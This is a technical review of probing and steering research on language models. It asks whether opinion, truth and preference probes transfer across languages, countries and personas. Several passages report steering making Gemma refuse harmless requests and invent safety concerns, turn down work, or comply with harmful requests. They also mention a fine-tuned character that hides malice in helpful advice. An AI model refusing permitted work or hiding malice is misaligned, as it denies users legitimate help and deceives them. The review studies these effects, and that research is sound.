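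Even clean steering would be indirect evidence about a probe. Let $g$ be the list of sensitivities of the answer to each number in the activation. A small push of size $\alpha$ along a direction $v$ changes the answer by about

$$\alpha \, (g \cdot v)$$

A probe works in Turkish if supported and opposed statements score differently, which depends on

$$w \cdot (\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

where the means come from Turkish statements that the model supports and opposes. The first expression doesn't contain those means. A direction that makes any reply sound more conservative would steer successfully in every language, even if the model's own Turkish stances varied along some other direction that an English probe can't detect.

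The size of the shift is a further problem. Gurgurov and colleagues measured strength in standard deviations of the activations along the direction, so a strength of 25 moves each head by 25 standard deviations. A probe has to work on activations within the normal range, and the model's response to such a large shift is weak evidence of what happens within that range.

In a larger study of values, *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote 14,400 dilemmas based on 12 officially promoted Chinese values, such as patriotism and the rule of law, and translated them into five other languages. Support for the values depended on the language: Mistral-7B's average score was 63.6 in Chinese and 91.4 in Russian. But steering vectors derived from the Chinese dilemmas also increased support in the other five languages. The same caution applies here as with the political texts,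 because the vectors came from contrasting two kinds of text (here, the option that upholds the value and the one that doesn't), and Xu and colleagues used them to change answers rather than to predict them.

Results for emotion follow the same pattern but are somewhat weaker in lower-resource languages. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports particularly strong steering in French, German and Italian, but limits for certain emotions in Hindi.

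### Are the directions misaligned?

In *Bias Beyond Borders*, Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) argue, by contrast, that a model's ideological directions differ between languages, and that this is why steering methods that assume a common direction fail. Their method, Cross-Lingual Alignment Steering, rotates each language's activations onto the English ones before steering.

The standard way to find such a rotation is to run the same statements in both languages, stack the activations as the rows of two matrices, $H_{\text{tr}}$ for Turkish and $H_{\text{en}}$ for English, and look for the $Q$ that solves

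$$\min_Q \lVert H_{\text{tr}}\,Q - H_{\text{en}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q^\top Q = I$$

The constraint makes $Q$ orthogonal, so it can rotate or reflect the activations but must preserve all lengths and angles. The exact solution is $Q = UV^\top$, where $U S V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $H_{\text{tr}}^\top H_{\text{en}}$. If Turkish activations are rotated English ones, this recovers the rotation, provided that the researcher first subtracts each language's mean. Fitting $Q$ requires translations but no stance labels.

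After alignment, Nadeem and colleagues average the difference between neutral and biased activations across languages. They steer the model along the resulting direction, less strongly when its next-word prediction is uncertain. They report stances in 32 languages on a scale from −10 to 10, where negative is left or libertarian. Steering moved the average from −1.10 to −0.37 in English, from −1.13 to −0.38 in Turkish and from 2.62 to 0.90 in Zulu. In every language, the stance kept its sign and between 31% and 44% of its original size.

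Good alignment should produce reductions this even, but so would an intervention that just made the model's answers blander, because the stance score is a classifier's confidence multiplied by a fixed weight, and vaguer answers get lower confidence. The smaller variance between languages after steering, which Nadeem and colleagues also cite, doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because shrinking every stance to a third of its size cuts the variance to a ninth whatever the cause.

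The comparison with an older method doesn't settle the question either. That method fits separate steering vectors in each language, and its results were less consistent, especially in Asian languages with little training data. Misalignment between languages can't explain this, because a vector fitted and used on Urdu activations never has to match English. More likely, vectors fitted on one language are noisy and averaging over many languages reduces the noise, which would help most if the languages largely shared the same directions.

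Nadeem and colleagues could test their claim directly by steering the model in Turkish with the English direction, with and without rotation, to see whether only the rotated version works. They don't report this comparison or the angle between the directions in any two languages. Their claim may be right, but a reduction in bias doesn't establish it.

Other work suggests that encoding is partly language-specific. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that English and Chinese, which both have plenty of training data, share more of the neurons associated with social bias than English and Filipino do. If this also holds for political stances, an English probe would be more likely to work in Chinese than in Filipino.

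If an English probe worked in Turkish only after rotation, that would show that the two languages arrange the statements in a similar way, not that the model has one direction for both. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) fitted rotations between separate models, each trained on a single language. The researchers then inserted rotated English activations into another language's model to change which capital city it named for a country. This succeeded for 85% of pairs of facts, compared with 98% for activations from the model's own language and about 50% for random ones. The rotation worked even though the models had no shared directions, since they were trained separately.

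Even if a model has similar activations for a sentence and its translation, a probe still needs to be tested in the new language. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) found that training an older kind of language model to make translations' activations more similar didn't reliably improve how well a classifier worked in new languages.

### Direct tests exist for truth but not for opinion

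No published study seems to have fitted an opinion probe in one language and applied it unchanged in another. Gurgurov and colleagues come closest, but they fitted their probes only on English and used the other languages only for steering.

The nearest work on moral judgment has a similar gap. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022) extended an English method, which computes a "moral direction" from verbs with good or bad connotations, to Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese. The researchers translated both the verbs and the test questions, so each language got its own direction. According to *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024), the scores correlated well with human judgments in most cases, and a model trained on parallel sentences gave strongly correlated scores across all the languages. The models were sentence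 encoders, which don't answer questions, and the labels were people's moral judgments, so the result concerns the moral tone of actions more than the model's own verdicts.

Researchers have directly tested whether truth probes transfer between languages. *Truth is Universal* (2024) found that the two directions that separate true from false statements in English, one of which reverses when a statement is negated, also describe German statements. Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest test in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*. One of their datasets contains questions with true or false premises, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?", in eight languages, including English, Khmer and Lao. For each language, they fitted a linear classifier at every layer, using the last token of the question, and then tested it unchanged on the other seven.

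On Qwen2.5-7B, transfer was worst at layer 3 and best at layer 19 of 28. At layer 19, a probe fitted on English had 89% accuracy in English and 79% in Khmer, the hardest language to transfer to. Probes fitted on Khmer transferred more consistently to the other languages than probes fitted on those languages did to Khmer. Xiao and colleagues take this to mean that English shares the features that work in Khmer and has additional ones that Khmer lacks. Transfer in Llama also peaked in the middle of the network and declined in the final layers. This pattern fits the idea that models convert a prompt into a form shared across languages, process it in that form, and convert back to the original language near the end.

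Choosing an opinion probe's layer by English accuracy alone could rule out a probe that works better in another language. Gurgurov and colleagues' best English head was in layer 30 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, among the late layers where truth probes transfer poorly. They also found heads with over 0.80 accuracy in layers 11 and 13, and one of those might well do better in Turkish despite its lower score in English.

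Xiao and colleagues also tried two repairs that correspond to the shifted score and the changed direction. In mean-shifting, they added the difference between the two languages' average activations to every activation in the new language, which removes the offset $m$ and leaves the direction alone. In linear projection, they found the matrix $W$ that best maps one language's activations onto the other's,

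$$\min_W \lVert X_{\text{source}} - X_{\text{target}}\,W \rVert^2$$

with no requirement that $W$ be a rotation. Both repairs improved transfer, and projection largely closed the gap between languages. For an opinion probe, a gain from mean-shifting would point to shifted scores, and a further gain from projection would suggest a changed direction.

The second inference is weaker because an unrestricted matrix can do more than rotate. When Xiao and colleagues projected activations from a well-resourced language onto those of a poorly resourced one, probes fitted on the poorly resourced language did better on the projected activations than on activations from their own language, apparently because the projection also removed noise. An orthogonal matrix would be a stricter test. They also report accuracy rather than AUROC, so part of the ten-point drop from English to Khmer may come from a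 badly placed threshold, which would not affect AUROC.

Their results also show how much worse a model's answers can be than its activations would suggest. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct handled 31% of the false-premise questions correctly in English and 8% in Khmer, a much bigger gap than the probes showed. A probe can be more accurate than the model's answers here, because whether Google released ChatGPT doesn't depend on what the model says. But if a model gives garbled or noncommittal answers about the wealth tax in Khmer, a researcher can't tell whether a probe reading of "support" is a stance the model failed to express or a probe error.

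### Changing the country but not the language

An English probe on American politics and a Turkish questionnaire on Turkish politics differ in both language and country. Nourji shows how much the country matters by itself. The study fitted probes on members of Congress and on 695 members of the European Parliament from 15 countries who served between 1999 and 2004. Every prompt was in English. The labels for the European members were left–right scores computed from their votes by the method used for American lawmakers.

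On the European data, the best head's correlation with the scores was 0.42 for Llama 2, 0.67 for Llama 3.1 and 0.46 for Qwen 2.5, compared with 0.83 to 0.88 for the 2019–2021 Congress. Probes for the Congresses of 1999 to 2005 still reached 0.80 to 0.87, so the age of the European data isn't the main reason for the gap. The European probes also overfitted more. On Llama 2, the best head's correlation was 0.13 lower for held-out politicians than for those it was fitted on, compared with 0.02 lower for Congress.

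Nourji suggests that most European members appear less often in English text than American lawmakers do, that much of the text about them is in other languages, and that the European left–right scale may not match the American one. The number of parties may matter too, since no single two-way split explains as much of the difference between members in a parliament with many groups as the split between the two parties does in Congress.

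These refitted probes can't measure transfer from Congress to the European Parliament, but they show that readings can become much weaker even when the language stays the same. If a probe fitted on American politicians did badly on Turkish politicians described in Turkish, we couldn't attribute the poor result to language without also testing those politicians in English.

A cleaner design would vary the language and the country independently. A researcher could fit a probe on American policy statements in English, then apply it to the same statements in Turkish and to Turkish policy statements in both languages, collecting the model's answers each time. Barmettler's Swiss referenda have official texts in each national language, so a researcher could use them to vary the language alone without machine translation. Fitting a probe on the German versions and applying it unchanged to the French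 and Italian ones would be the first direct test of this kind for opinions.

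## Does a probe fitted on the default assistant follow the preferences of other personas?

A persona often changes the model's stance, which a translation should not do, so the readings of a probe fitted on the default assistant have to change too. The most thorough test of this concerns preferences between tasks rather than political opinions. Gilg and colleagues fitted probes to the choices that Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B make by default, then applied them unchanged while the models played other characters, including one that enjoys causing harm.

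### From choices to utilities

The data are the model's choices between pairs of tasks. Each prompt contains two tasks and an instruction to pick one, start the reply with "Task A:" or "Task B:", and complete that task. The 6,000 tasks come from five public collections and include real ChatGPT queries, competition math and harmful requests. The model's choices are its revealed preferences, as opposed to its stated ones.

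To turn choices into numbers, Gilg and colleagues give each task a utility $\mu$ and assume that

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \Phi(\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of 1 means that the model picks A 84% of the time. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, A should beat C 98% of the time. Real choices needn't be that consistent, so the fit finds the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. In an earlier forum report on the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, about 15 comparisons per task gave utilities that correlated at 0.94 with those from repeat runs.

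Adding 10 to every utility would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so the scale has no meaningful zero. The utilities can show that a model would rather write a story than fix code, but not whether it likes either. The results below are therefore correlations, which stay the same when the utilities are shifted or rescaled.

The model then reads each task by itself. On Gemma the probe reads the end-of-turn token, which closes the user's message. On Qwen the researchers chose a token just after it, the last one before the reply. They fitted a ridge probe on 5,000 tasks and tested it on the other 1,000, using utilities from a separate run of choices. The correlation was 0.867 on Gemma and 0.943 on Qwen. When they held out each of 14 topics in turn and tested on it, the correlation was 0.834 on Gemma and 0.872 on Qwen.

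### Evaluative and descriptive representations

A probe could predict Gemma's preferences fairly well without detecting anything like a preference. Gemma strongly prefers math and avoids harmful requests, so the probe would only need to recognize math problems and harmful requests. Gilg and colleagues call representations of such features descriptive. They call a representation evaluative if it encodes how much the model favors something and helps determine what it chooses. In their example, a model could represent an ice cream as cold (descriptive) or as good (evaluative).

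Success on unseen topics is evidence against the crudest descriptive account, but not against subtler ones. In the forum report, a probe fitted on activations from Gemma's base model, which had not been trained as an assistant, predicted the assistant's utilities on unseen topics at 0.63, compared with 0.82 for a probe fitted on the assistant itself. The first text-encoder baseline scored only 0.35, but a reader pointed out that the encoder was tiny, and a much larger one came close to the base model's result. Much of what the assistant prefers can therefore be predicted from the task's text alone.

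A sharper test keeps the task fixed and changes the model's preferences. Gilg and colleagues added instructions such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" and measured, for each task, the change in how often the model chose it and the change in its probe score. On tasks about the subject of the instruction, the two changes correlated at about 0.95.

Part of that figure is easy to achieve because the instructions come in favorable and hostile versions. For example, the favorable ones might raise the choice rate by 1 unit on average and the hostile ones lower it by 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each group. A score that reflected only whether the instruction was favorable would then correlate at 0.96 with the changes in choice.

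In the forum report, the researchers also measured all the choices again under each instruction and fitted new utilities. These correlated with the default utilities at 0.11, so the instructions had rearranged the model's preferences almost completely. When the default probe was applied to activations recorded under the same instructions, its predictions correlated with the new utilities at 0.63.

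The result also held when the cues conflicted. For example, when "You hate cheese" precedes a math problem about cheese, the subject makes the task less appealing while the format makes it more appealing. Across eight subjects, the change in the probe's score correlated with the change in choices at 0.86. The correlation was 0.88 when the instructions expressed liking for a subject and dislike for a type of task, or the reverse.

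In the subtlest version, the model received a ten-sentence biography in which only one sentence varied, for example from "You are fascinated by TED talks on AI" to "You find TED talks on AI painfully dull." The probe ranked the task matching that sentence first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. Gilg and colleagues argue that a descriptive probe would miss such a small edit. That seems too strong, since a good text encoder might well register that the sentence and the task are both about TED talks, and that "fascinated" is positive while "painfully dull" is negative.

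The probe also separated true statements from false ones, although its training labels had nothing to do with truth. Their average scores differed by about 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. If the scores are normally distributed, these gaps correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.91 and 0.82. Gilg and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction represents something like "good" across contexts with little else in common.

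### A character who likes harmful tasks

The prompt for the evil persona, Damien Kross, describes cruelty as an end in itself, lists what he wants to help with (threats, sabotage, manipulation) and adds that constructive tasks disgust him. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless rewrites on the same topics. For each request, they filled the assistant's turn with a reply that fulfilled it and read the probe at the end of that reply.

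| | Default Assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Preference probe, harmful minus benign | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text-encoder probe, harmful minus benign | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Harmful exchanges scored far below harmless ones under the default assistant, but above them under the evil persona. This gap did not reverse for the text-encoder probe, which read the same conversations with the persona prompt included.

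A second persona, Aura, was used to check whether any unusual character would disrupt the probe's reading. Aura is an AI that has no particular preference for harm and believes it has an inner life. Under Aura, the gap shrank but didn't reverse.

The preference probe and the encoder do differ, but less sharply than the signs of their gaps suggest. The encoder's gap shrank by 69%, so the words of the prompt and conversation account for a large change by themselves. The preference probe's gap changed by 125% of its original size, enough to reverse its sign.

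The reversal is also narrow, appearing cleanly only on Gemma and only at the end of the prewritten reply. At the end of the user's message, the kind of position where the probe was fitted, the gap shrank toward zero on both models without crossing it, as it did on Qwen at the end of the reply. The encoder probe was also better than the preference probe at separating harmful requests from harmless ones at the end of the user's message. So the most striking result depends on the prewritten harmful answer, and we don't know how much of the reversal comes from the request and how much from that answer.

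### Predicting another persona's utilities

Gilg and colleagues also tested whether the Assistant's probe could predict a persona's preferences over the whole range of tasks, not just between harmful and benign ones. They first measured 15 personas on 500 tasks, then selected six whose preferences differed, so that the probe couldn't succeed just by transferring between nearly identical personas. The six were Aura, a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian, a slacker and the evil persona. Among these six and the Assistant, correlations between utilities ranged from −0.27 to +0.51.

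For each persona, the researchers collected choices over the 6,000 tasks and fitted new utilities to those choices. They recorded Gemma's activations with the persona prompt in place, scored them with the Assistant's probe, and compared the scores with the persona's own utilities on held-out tasks.

The baseline is the score a probe would get if it reproduced the Assistant's preferences regardless of the persona. For the evil persona, the baseline is −0.146 and the probe scored +0.243. The probe also beat the baseline for the other five personas, but the evil persona is the strongest evidence that it follows a persona's own preferences, because noisy measurements can't explain a change of sign.

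But 0.243 is a low correlation. Its square is 0.059, so the probe's scores account for about 6% of the variance in the evil persona's utilities. If both sets of numbers are bell-shaped, the share of task pairs that the probe puts in the right order is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(0.243)}{\pi} \approx 0.58$$

or 58 pairs in 100, where a coin would get 50. A probe that reproduced the Assistant's preferences would get about 45.

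Nor does beating the baseline mean that the probe has mostly switched to the new persona's preferences. Suppose its score were a noiseless mixture of one part Assistant utility and $k$ parts evil utility, both scaled to the same spread, with a correlation of $\rho$ between them. The score's correlation with the evil utilities would be

$$r = \frac{k + \rho}{\sqrt{1 + k^2 + 2k\rho}}$$

With $\rho = -0.146$, $k \approx 0.39$ is enough to give 0.243, so a score that weighted the Assistant's preferences about two and a half times as heavily as the evil persona's would pass the test.

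### The seven-by-seven matrix

Gilg and colleagues then fitted a probe on each of the seven personas and applied it to the other six, giving 42 ordered pairs. Every correlation was positive and exceeded the correlation between the two personas' utilities. The average was about 0.44 and hardly changed between layers 25 and 53.

Transfer between two personas was often stronger in one direction than the other. The two directions typically differed by 0.19, and for the evil persona and the mathematician they differed by 0.45. The contrarian's probe transferred best at every layer, although it was the worst of the seven at predicting its own persona. The slacker's probe transferred worst and predicted its own persona best. Perhaps the slacker's preference for short, easy tasks is simple to predict from the task itself, so its probe can fit well without capturing anything more general. A high score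 in the framing where a probe was fitted does not reliably predict how well it will do in others.

When a probe fitted on one non-default persona was applied to another, its predictions were, on average, closer to the preferences of the persona it was fitted on than to those of the persona the model was playing. Over the 30 such pairs, the mean correlations were 0.674 and 0.43, respectively. Controlling for the utilities of the persona being played barely changed the 0.674 correlation (0.672).

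This is a serious problem for anyone using the probe to measure opinions under a persona that was missing from the training data. The probe responds to the change of persona, but much of its output may still reflect the persona it was fitted on. Gilg and colleagues give a similar warning about deception probes, which researchers fit on one set of personas and may later apply to a very different one.

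In the abstract, Gilg and colleagues call the preference representation "largely shared across personas". In the conclusion, they write only that personas share some of the underlying machinery and that the picture is not yet conclusive. The conclusion's more cautious wording fits an average correlation of 0.44 much better.

### No sign of one agent behind the masks

One popular view of language models is that a single underlying agent, sometimes called the Shoggoth, plays every persona. If that agent had preferences, they might influence every persona's activations, and probes fitted on any persona might detect them. Gilg and colleagues call such a shared influence a persona-independent preference attractor, and the Assistant is the obvious candidate for one.

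For each pair of training and evaluated personas, one test removed the part of the probe's predictions that the two personas' utilities could explain, then correlated the remainder with a third persona's utilities. If the Assistant were the attractor, its correlation should stand out. It ranked second, behind the mathematician's and within noise of Aura's and the strategist's. Only the evil persona's correlation was negative.

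The finding is therefore that none of the seven personas plays a special role. The method can only detect an attractor that resembles one of them, so it could miss an underlying agent with quite different preferences. The finding does not by itself settle who holds a preference.

### Steering

Gilg and colleagues also tested whether the direction affects choices. At layer 23 of Gemma, they added the Assistant probe's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. Full strength was about 6% of the typical length of an activation. At that strength, the default Assistant chose the favored task 99% of the time, and it chose that task 1% of the time when the signs were reversed. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

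Steering also worked under all six personas. On average, it moved the choice rate from about 5% to 95%, and the smallest change was 81 percentage points. Steering only one of the two tasks had roughly half the effect.

These effects are far larger than the 17-point effect in the forum report, which used a probe from layer 31 for steering. In later tests on Gemma, steering worked best between layers 17 and 26, even though the probe predicted utilities best around layer 32. The choice of layer is probably the main reason for the difference.

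The steering result is stronger than the prediction result, but it doesn't make up for the weak prediction. As in the cross-language experiments, a direction can push choices under every persona even if each persona's own preferences vary mostly along other directions. The direction also doesn't seem necessary for the model's choices. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from the activations, the model made the same choice as before on 98–99% of pairs, and removing a random direction disrupted choices more. They suggest that the model spreads its choice over many directions, though they acknowledge that one dimension out of 5,376 may be too few to matter.

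The researchers don't claim the direction is unique. After removing it, they fitted a second probe on what remained. This probe predicted utilities almost as well as the first on familiar topics but failed on unseen ones. Yet across about 20 persona prompts, the second direction tracked the personas' utilities nearly as well as the first (a median correlation of 0.55, against 0.58 for the first).

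### Does the vector read compliance?

Compliance with instructions could explain the evil persona's reversal without any evaluation. The prompt tells the model to favor harm, so a harmful reply follows the prompt. A direction that tracked how well a task or reply complied with the current instructions would also change sign, and it would pass the cheese tests.

Gilg and colleagues answer with examples of steering Gemma in open-ended conversation, with no persona. When they steered Gemma in the negative direction, it refused harmless requests and invented safety concerns. Positive steering made it assert its own preferences and turn down work as beneath it. Its stated willingness went from 0 to 12 out of 10. The model was uncooperative at both extremes, for opposite reasons, so the direction can't simply represent obedience.

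That rules out the simplest version of the objection. But in other tests, compliance mostly rose along the direction. The positive push raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. The negative push lowered compliance from 100% to 70% on benign requests and to 35% on sensitive ones.

Steering under the evil persona is also ambiguous. On questions that invite self-reflection, positive steering raised the answers' average evilness rating from 3.14 to 4.9. Under the default Assistant, the same steering left the rating at the bottom of the scale (1.02). Gilg and colleagues conclude that the direction amplifies whichever persona is active, and note that these questions contain nothing to refuse.

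One of their transcripts suggests otherwise. Asked what makes a meaningful life, the unsteered model refused to play the character Kross and described itself as a harmless assistant. When steered, it answered as Kross. So the model can refuse the role even when the question is innocent. A direction for going along with the prompt would produce more evil answers under the evil prompt, but none without a prompt asking for them.

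A reader of the forum report raised a related worry that the probe might track what is likely to appear in the model's next words rather than what the model prefers. The reply was that the probe reads one task at a time, so there is no upcoming choice for it to detect. This answers the worry about choices, but each task is also a request, and at the end of the user's message the model is about to carry it out or decline. The probe could still be reading part of that decision.

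Compliance explains the default ranking less well. With no persona or stated likes, harmless tasks fit the instructions equally well, yet the model prefers some to others, and the probe predicts its preferences on topics it wasn't fitted on.

### Does it read the words of the prompt?

The comparison with the text encoder is the main check on whether the probe reacts to wording. It gave evidence against that explanation in the harm test, but not in the test on true and false statements, because there the instruction to always lie reversed the readings of both probes.

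Gilg and colleagues present this as evidence that the encoder is a demanding baseline, since it can change sign and its failure to do so under the evil persona is therefore informative. That reasoning is fair, but the reversal on truth is also weak evidence of evaluation inside Gemma, because a model that only embeds text produces it too. On their account, the preference probe differs from the encoder in how far its readings shift with the persona.

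The placement of the persona prompt may also matter. The study put the prompt in the user's turn with the task, not in a separate system message, so the end-of-turn token closes a message containing both the character's likes and the task to evaluate. The model may treat that whole message as a user's request for role-play, and the results might not carry over unchanged to a persona that a developer sets in a system message. The political personas in the same study raise further problems because the two models responded to them differently.

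### Characters with no prompt to read

For a prompted persona, it is hard to tell whether the probe follows the persona's preferences or responds to how well a task matches the prompt. The slacker's prompt says that he likes quick, easy tasks, so the tasks he prefers are also the ones that best match the prompt. Fine-tuning can help separate these explanations because it can build a character into the model's weights, with no description in the prompt for the probe to pick up.

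Gilg and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, using characters that other researchers had trained. A probe fitted on the ordinary model beat the baseline for all eleven, including one trained to hide malice in apparently helpful advice. But they picked the best layer separately for each character, which makes the result look better than it is.

One test used a Qwen model fine-tuned for the study to act as a sadist. The default persona's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of only +0.05 with the default persona's, although each probe worked well on its own persona (0.94 for the default and 0.71 for the sadist). The sadist prompt was also used when recording the activations, so the lack of a prompt can't explain the failure.

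Together with the forum report, that makes four attempts to read a hostile character with a probe fitted on the ordinary assistant.

| Character | Model | Source of the character | Correlation with its utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil persona | Gemma-3-27B | prompt | +0.243 |
| Sadist, forum report | Gemma-3-27B | prompt | −0.16 |
| Malicious adviser | Llama 3.1 8B | fine-tuning | +0.25 |
| Sadist | Qwen-3.5-122B | fine-tuning and prompt | −0.10 |

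The first two rows are the most troubling because their correlations have opposite signs for the same model and, by name and description, the same character, Damien Kross. The studies used different sets of tasks, neighboring tokens and neighboring layers, and it isn't clear which difference changed the sign. A probe with a correlation of −0.16 might still beat an even lower baseline, but it would put the character's tasks in the wrong order more often than not. In the forum report, a probe fitted on a milder villain did much better on the sadist, at 0.68. This suggests that a probe could read his preferences, but that the default assistant was a poor persona to fit it on.

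Steering also had little effect on Qwen. In a pilot on ten pairs of tasks, the largest swing at any of six layers was 6 points, compared with 94 on Gemma, and steering up to 40 times harder made little difference. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components, and steering along a single direction is known to work less well on such models. Gilg and colleagues also suggest that smaller models may represent all their personas' preferences along the same few directions, while larger ones have the capacity to represent them separately. If so, an opinion probe fitted on the default assistant would follow other personas less well as models grow, but one fine-tuned character and ten pairs of tasks are too little evidence to tell.

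## What does a political system prompt do to probes fitted without one?

The preference probe that Gilg and colleagues fitted on the default assistant generalized only partly to other characters. Kozlowski and colleagues ran a comparable test with political characters, using four system prompts: an empty one, "Respond as a helpful AI assistant", "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" and "Respond as an American conservative Republican". Most of their results come from Llama 3.1 8B, with repeats on seven other models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. They measured how each prompt changes the relations between concepts inside the model. They also took truth and morality probes fitted with no system prompt and applied them, unchanged, to statements that divide liberals from conservatives.

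### Building an axis from ten word pairs

A semantic axis is a direction in the activations that runs from one meaning to its opposite, such as from bad to good. Kozlowski and colleagues build each axis from ten pairs of opposites, like "good" and "bad" or "great" and "terrible". They put every word into five short prompts ("What does 'great' mean to you?"), record the activation at the last token of each, and average the five to get a single list of numbers $h$ for the word. The axis is the average difference within the pairs:

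$$a = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\left(h(\text{positive}_j) - h(\text{negative}_j)\right)$$

This is the class-means method for fitting a probe, with single words in place of statements.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two axes align. If the good–bad and liberal–conservative axes are perpendicular, an activation can move toward "good" without moving toward either political pole. But if their cosine similarity is 0.4, moving the activation along the good–bad axis toward "good" also moves it somewhat toward "liberal".

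Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, give some reason to take these angles seriously. They placed 360 words on 32 axes and compared the positions with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. The correlation was above 0.3 on every axis and above 0.8 on the best ones. When two axes had a high cosine, people's ratings on the two scales also tended to be linked. The angles also affected the model's behavior. If adding the beautiful–ugly direction to "piano" makes the model call a piano beautiful, the model also becomes more likely to call it soft.

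### How the axes move under a persona

Kozlowski and colleagues placed 9,493 common English words on 33 axes under each of the four prompts. With no system prompt, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis was unrelated to its position on the good–bad axis (a correlation of .02). The helpful-assistant prompt produced a weak link between "liberal" and "good" (.21). This link was much stronger under the liberal persona (.75), and the conservative persona reversed it, linking "conservative" with "good" (.79).

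The angles between the axes changed in the same way. Positive numbers in this table mean that "liberal" goes with the named pole, and negative numbers mean that "conservative" does. With no system prompt, all five values were between −.03 and .10.

| Pole | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| us (rather than them) | .52 | −.48 |
| good | .39 | −.47 |
| successful | .40 | −.45 |
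| strong | .37 | −.46 |
| wise | .39 | −.37 |

Under the liberal persona, the cosine between "liberal" and "good" is only .39, although the correlation across words is .75. These can differ because the correlation is close to the weighted cosine used for comparing probes, which counts only directions in which the activations vary. Word activations seem to vary a good deal along the directions these two axes share.

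Because Kozlowski and colleagues rebuilt both the words and the axes under each prompt, these results don't show whether an old probe still works.

The largest change is the least surprising, because the system prompt contains the words "liberal Democrat" or "conservative Republican". A model given such an instruction might treat anything resembling those words as "us" and "good" without having any richer political outlook. Changes on other axes are harder to explain this way, since neither prompt mentions collectives or hardness. Under the liberal persona, "collective" (as opposed to "individual") aligned with "good" at .29 and with "strong" at .35, while under the conservative persona both links nearly vanished. "Hard" (as opposed to "soft") aligned with "good" at .29 under the conservative persona but not under the liberal one.

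To see whether other models change in the same way, Kozlowski and colleagues subtracted the conservative cosine from the liberal one for each of the 528 pairs of axes, then correlated these differences between models. The average correlation was .84 over the 28 pairs of models. They also trained simple word-embedding models, which learn a fixed list of numbers for each word from the words that appear near it, on 69 million tokens each of liberal and conservative text from news sites, podcasts and campaign emails. The differences between the liberal and conservative embeddings correlated with those between the personas at .64 on average. So a one-sentence prompt shifts the model's concepts in roughly the same way that liberal and conservative writing differ.

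Party labels may account for much of both correlations. The liberal–conservative axis appears in only 32 of the 528 pairs, but it changed far more than any other axis, so those pairs could dominate the result. Leaving them out would show how much of the agreement comes from the other axes. Kozlowski and colleagues also chose the word embedding settings after trying several, and did not preregister the choice.

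Steering tests whether the rearrangement affects the model's behavior. The model was pushed along one axis while it rated a word on another, for example toward "soft" while it chose between "good" and "bad". Under the conservative persona, the side effects on these ratings correlated at .74 with predictions from that persona's own angles, .64 with those from the helpful assistant's and .57 with those from the liberal persona's. Under the liberal persona, the correlations were .59 for its own angles, .54 for the assistant's and .44 for the conservative persona's. The rearrangement therefore affects what the model does. But even the opposing persona's angles predicted the side effects fairly well, so the two personas still share most of their conceptual structure.

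### Fixed probes on settled and contested statements

Kozlowski and colleagues trained the probes for the transfer test on data free of politics. GPT-5-mini wrote 4,596 pairs of true and false claims from 1,149 Wikipedia articles on uncontroversial subjects. In one pair, the true claim calls *2001: A Space Odyssey* a science fiction film and the false one calls it a romantic comedy. The morality data were 4,000 pairs of actions, such as telling a supervisor honestly that you are sick and lying about it. The probes read the last token before the reply.

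The researchers fitted three kinds of probe on these data:

- a logistic regression on all 4,096 numbers in the activation;
- a logistic regression on eight features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, have a recognizable meaning, which makes them attractive for monitoring;
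- a probe built from the activations of hand-picked words, such as "accurate" and "false", which leaves it less room to learn quirks of the training statements.

With no system prompt, the truth probes classified 94–99% of held-out ordinary statements correctly, and the morality probes about 99%. Accuracy stayed high under both political personas, except that the sparse-autoencoder truth probe fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona, making about four times as many errors. A shift in all the scores could account for part of that drop.

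The contested items were 360 factual claims on 12 topics, including election integrity and climate change, and 300 actions on 30 topics, including abortion and gun ownership. Liberals would be expected to endorse half of the items and conservatives the other half. The same probes' readings on these items depended heavily on the persona.

With no system prompt, the full-activation probe gave liberal factual claims a median probability of 86% of being true. The liberal persona raised this to 98%. Under the conservative persona, the median fell well below 50% for all three probes. The contrast was clearest on the moral items, where the three probes' median probabilities of "acceptable" for conservative stances ranged from 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and from 67% to 97% under the conservative one.

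Switching from the liberal persona to the conservative one lowered the readings for liberal positions and raised them for conservative ones, so a common offset can't explain the pattern. The wording of the statements can't explain it either, because it didn't change. Unlike the probes fitted on politicians' tweets, these probes had little opportunity to learn partisan vocabulary, because their training data contained no politics.

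The liberal persona seemed to have little effect on liberal moral stances, perhaps because the probes already rated nearly all of them acceptable. Probabilities can barely rise when they are already near 100%, but the raw score $w \cdot x + b$ has no upper limit, so comparing raw scores would show whether the persona raised them for these stances too.

The results on the other seven models are broadly similar, but on Gemma 3 4B the truth probe's readings of conservative claims moved significantly in the wrong direction. Effect sizes are hard to compare between models because the probes sit at different depths. The researchers chose each model's layer by accuracy on ordinary items, which put the probe just past halfway through the two Llama models and more than three-quarters of the way through the others.

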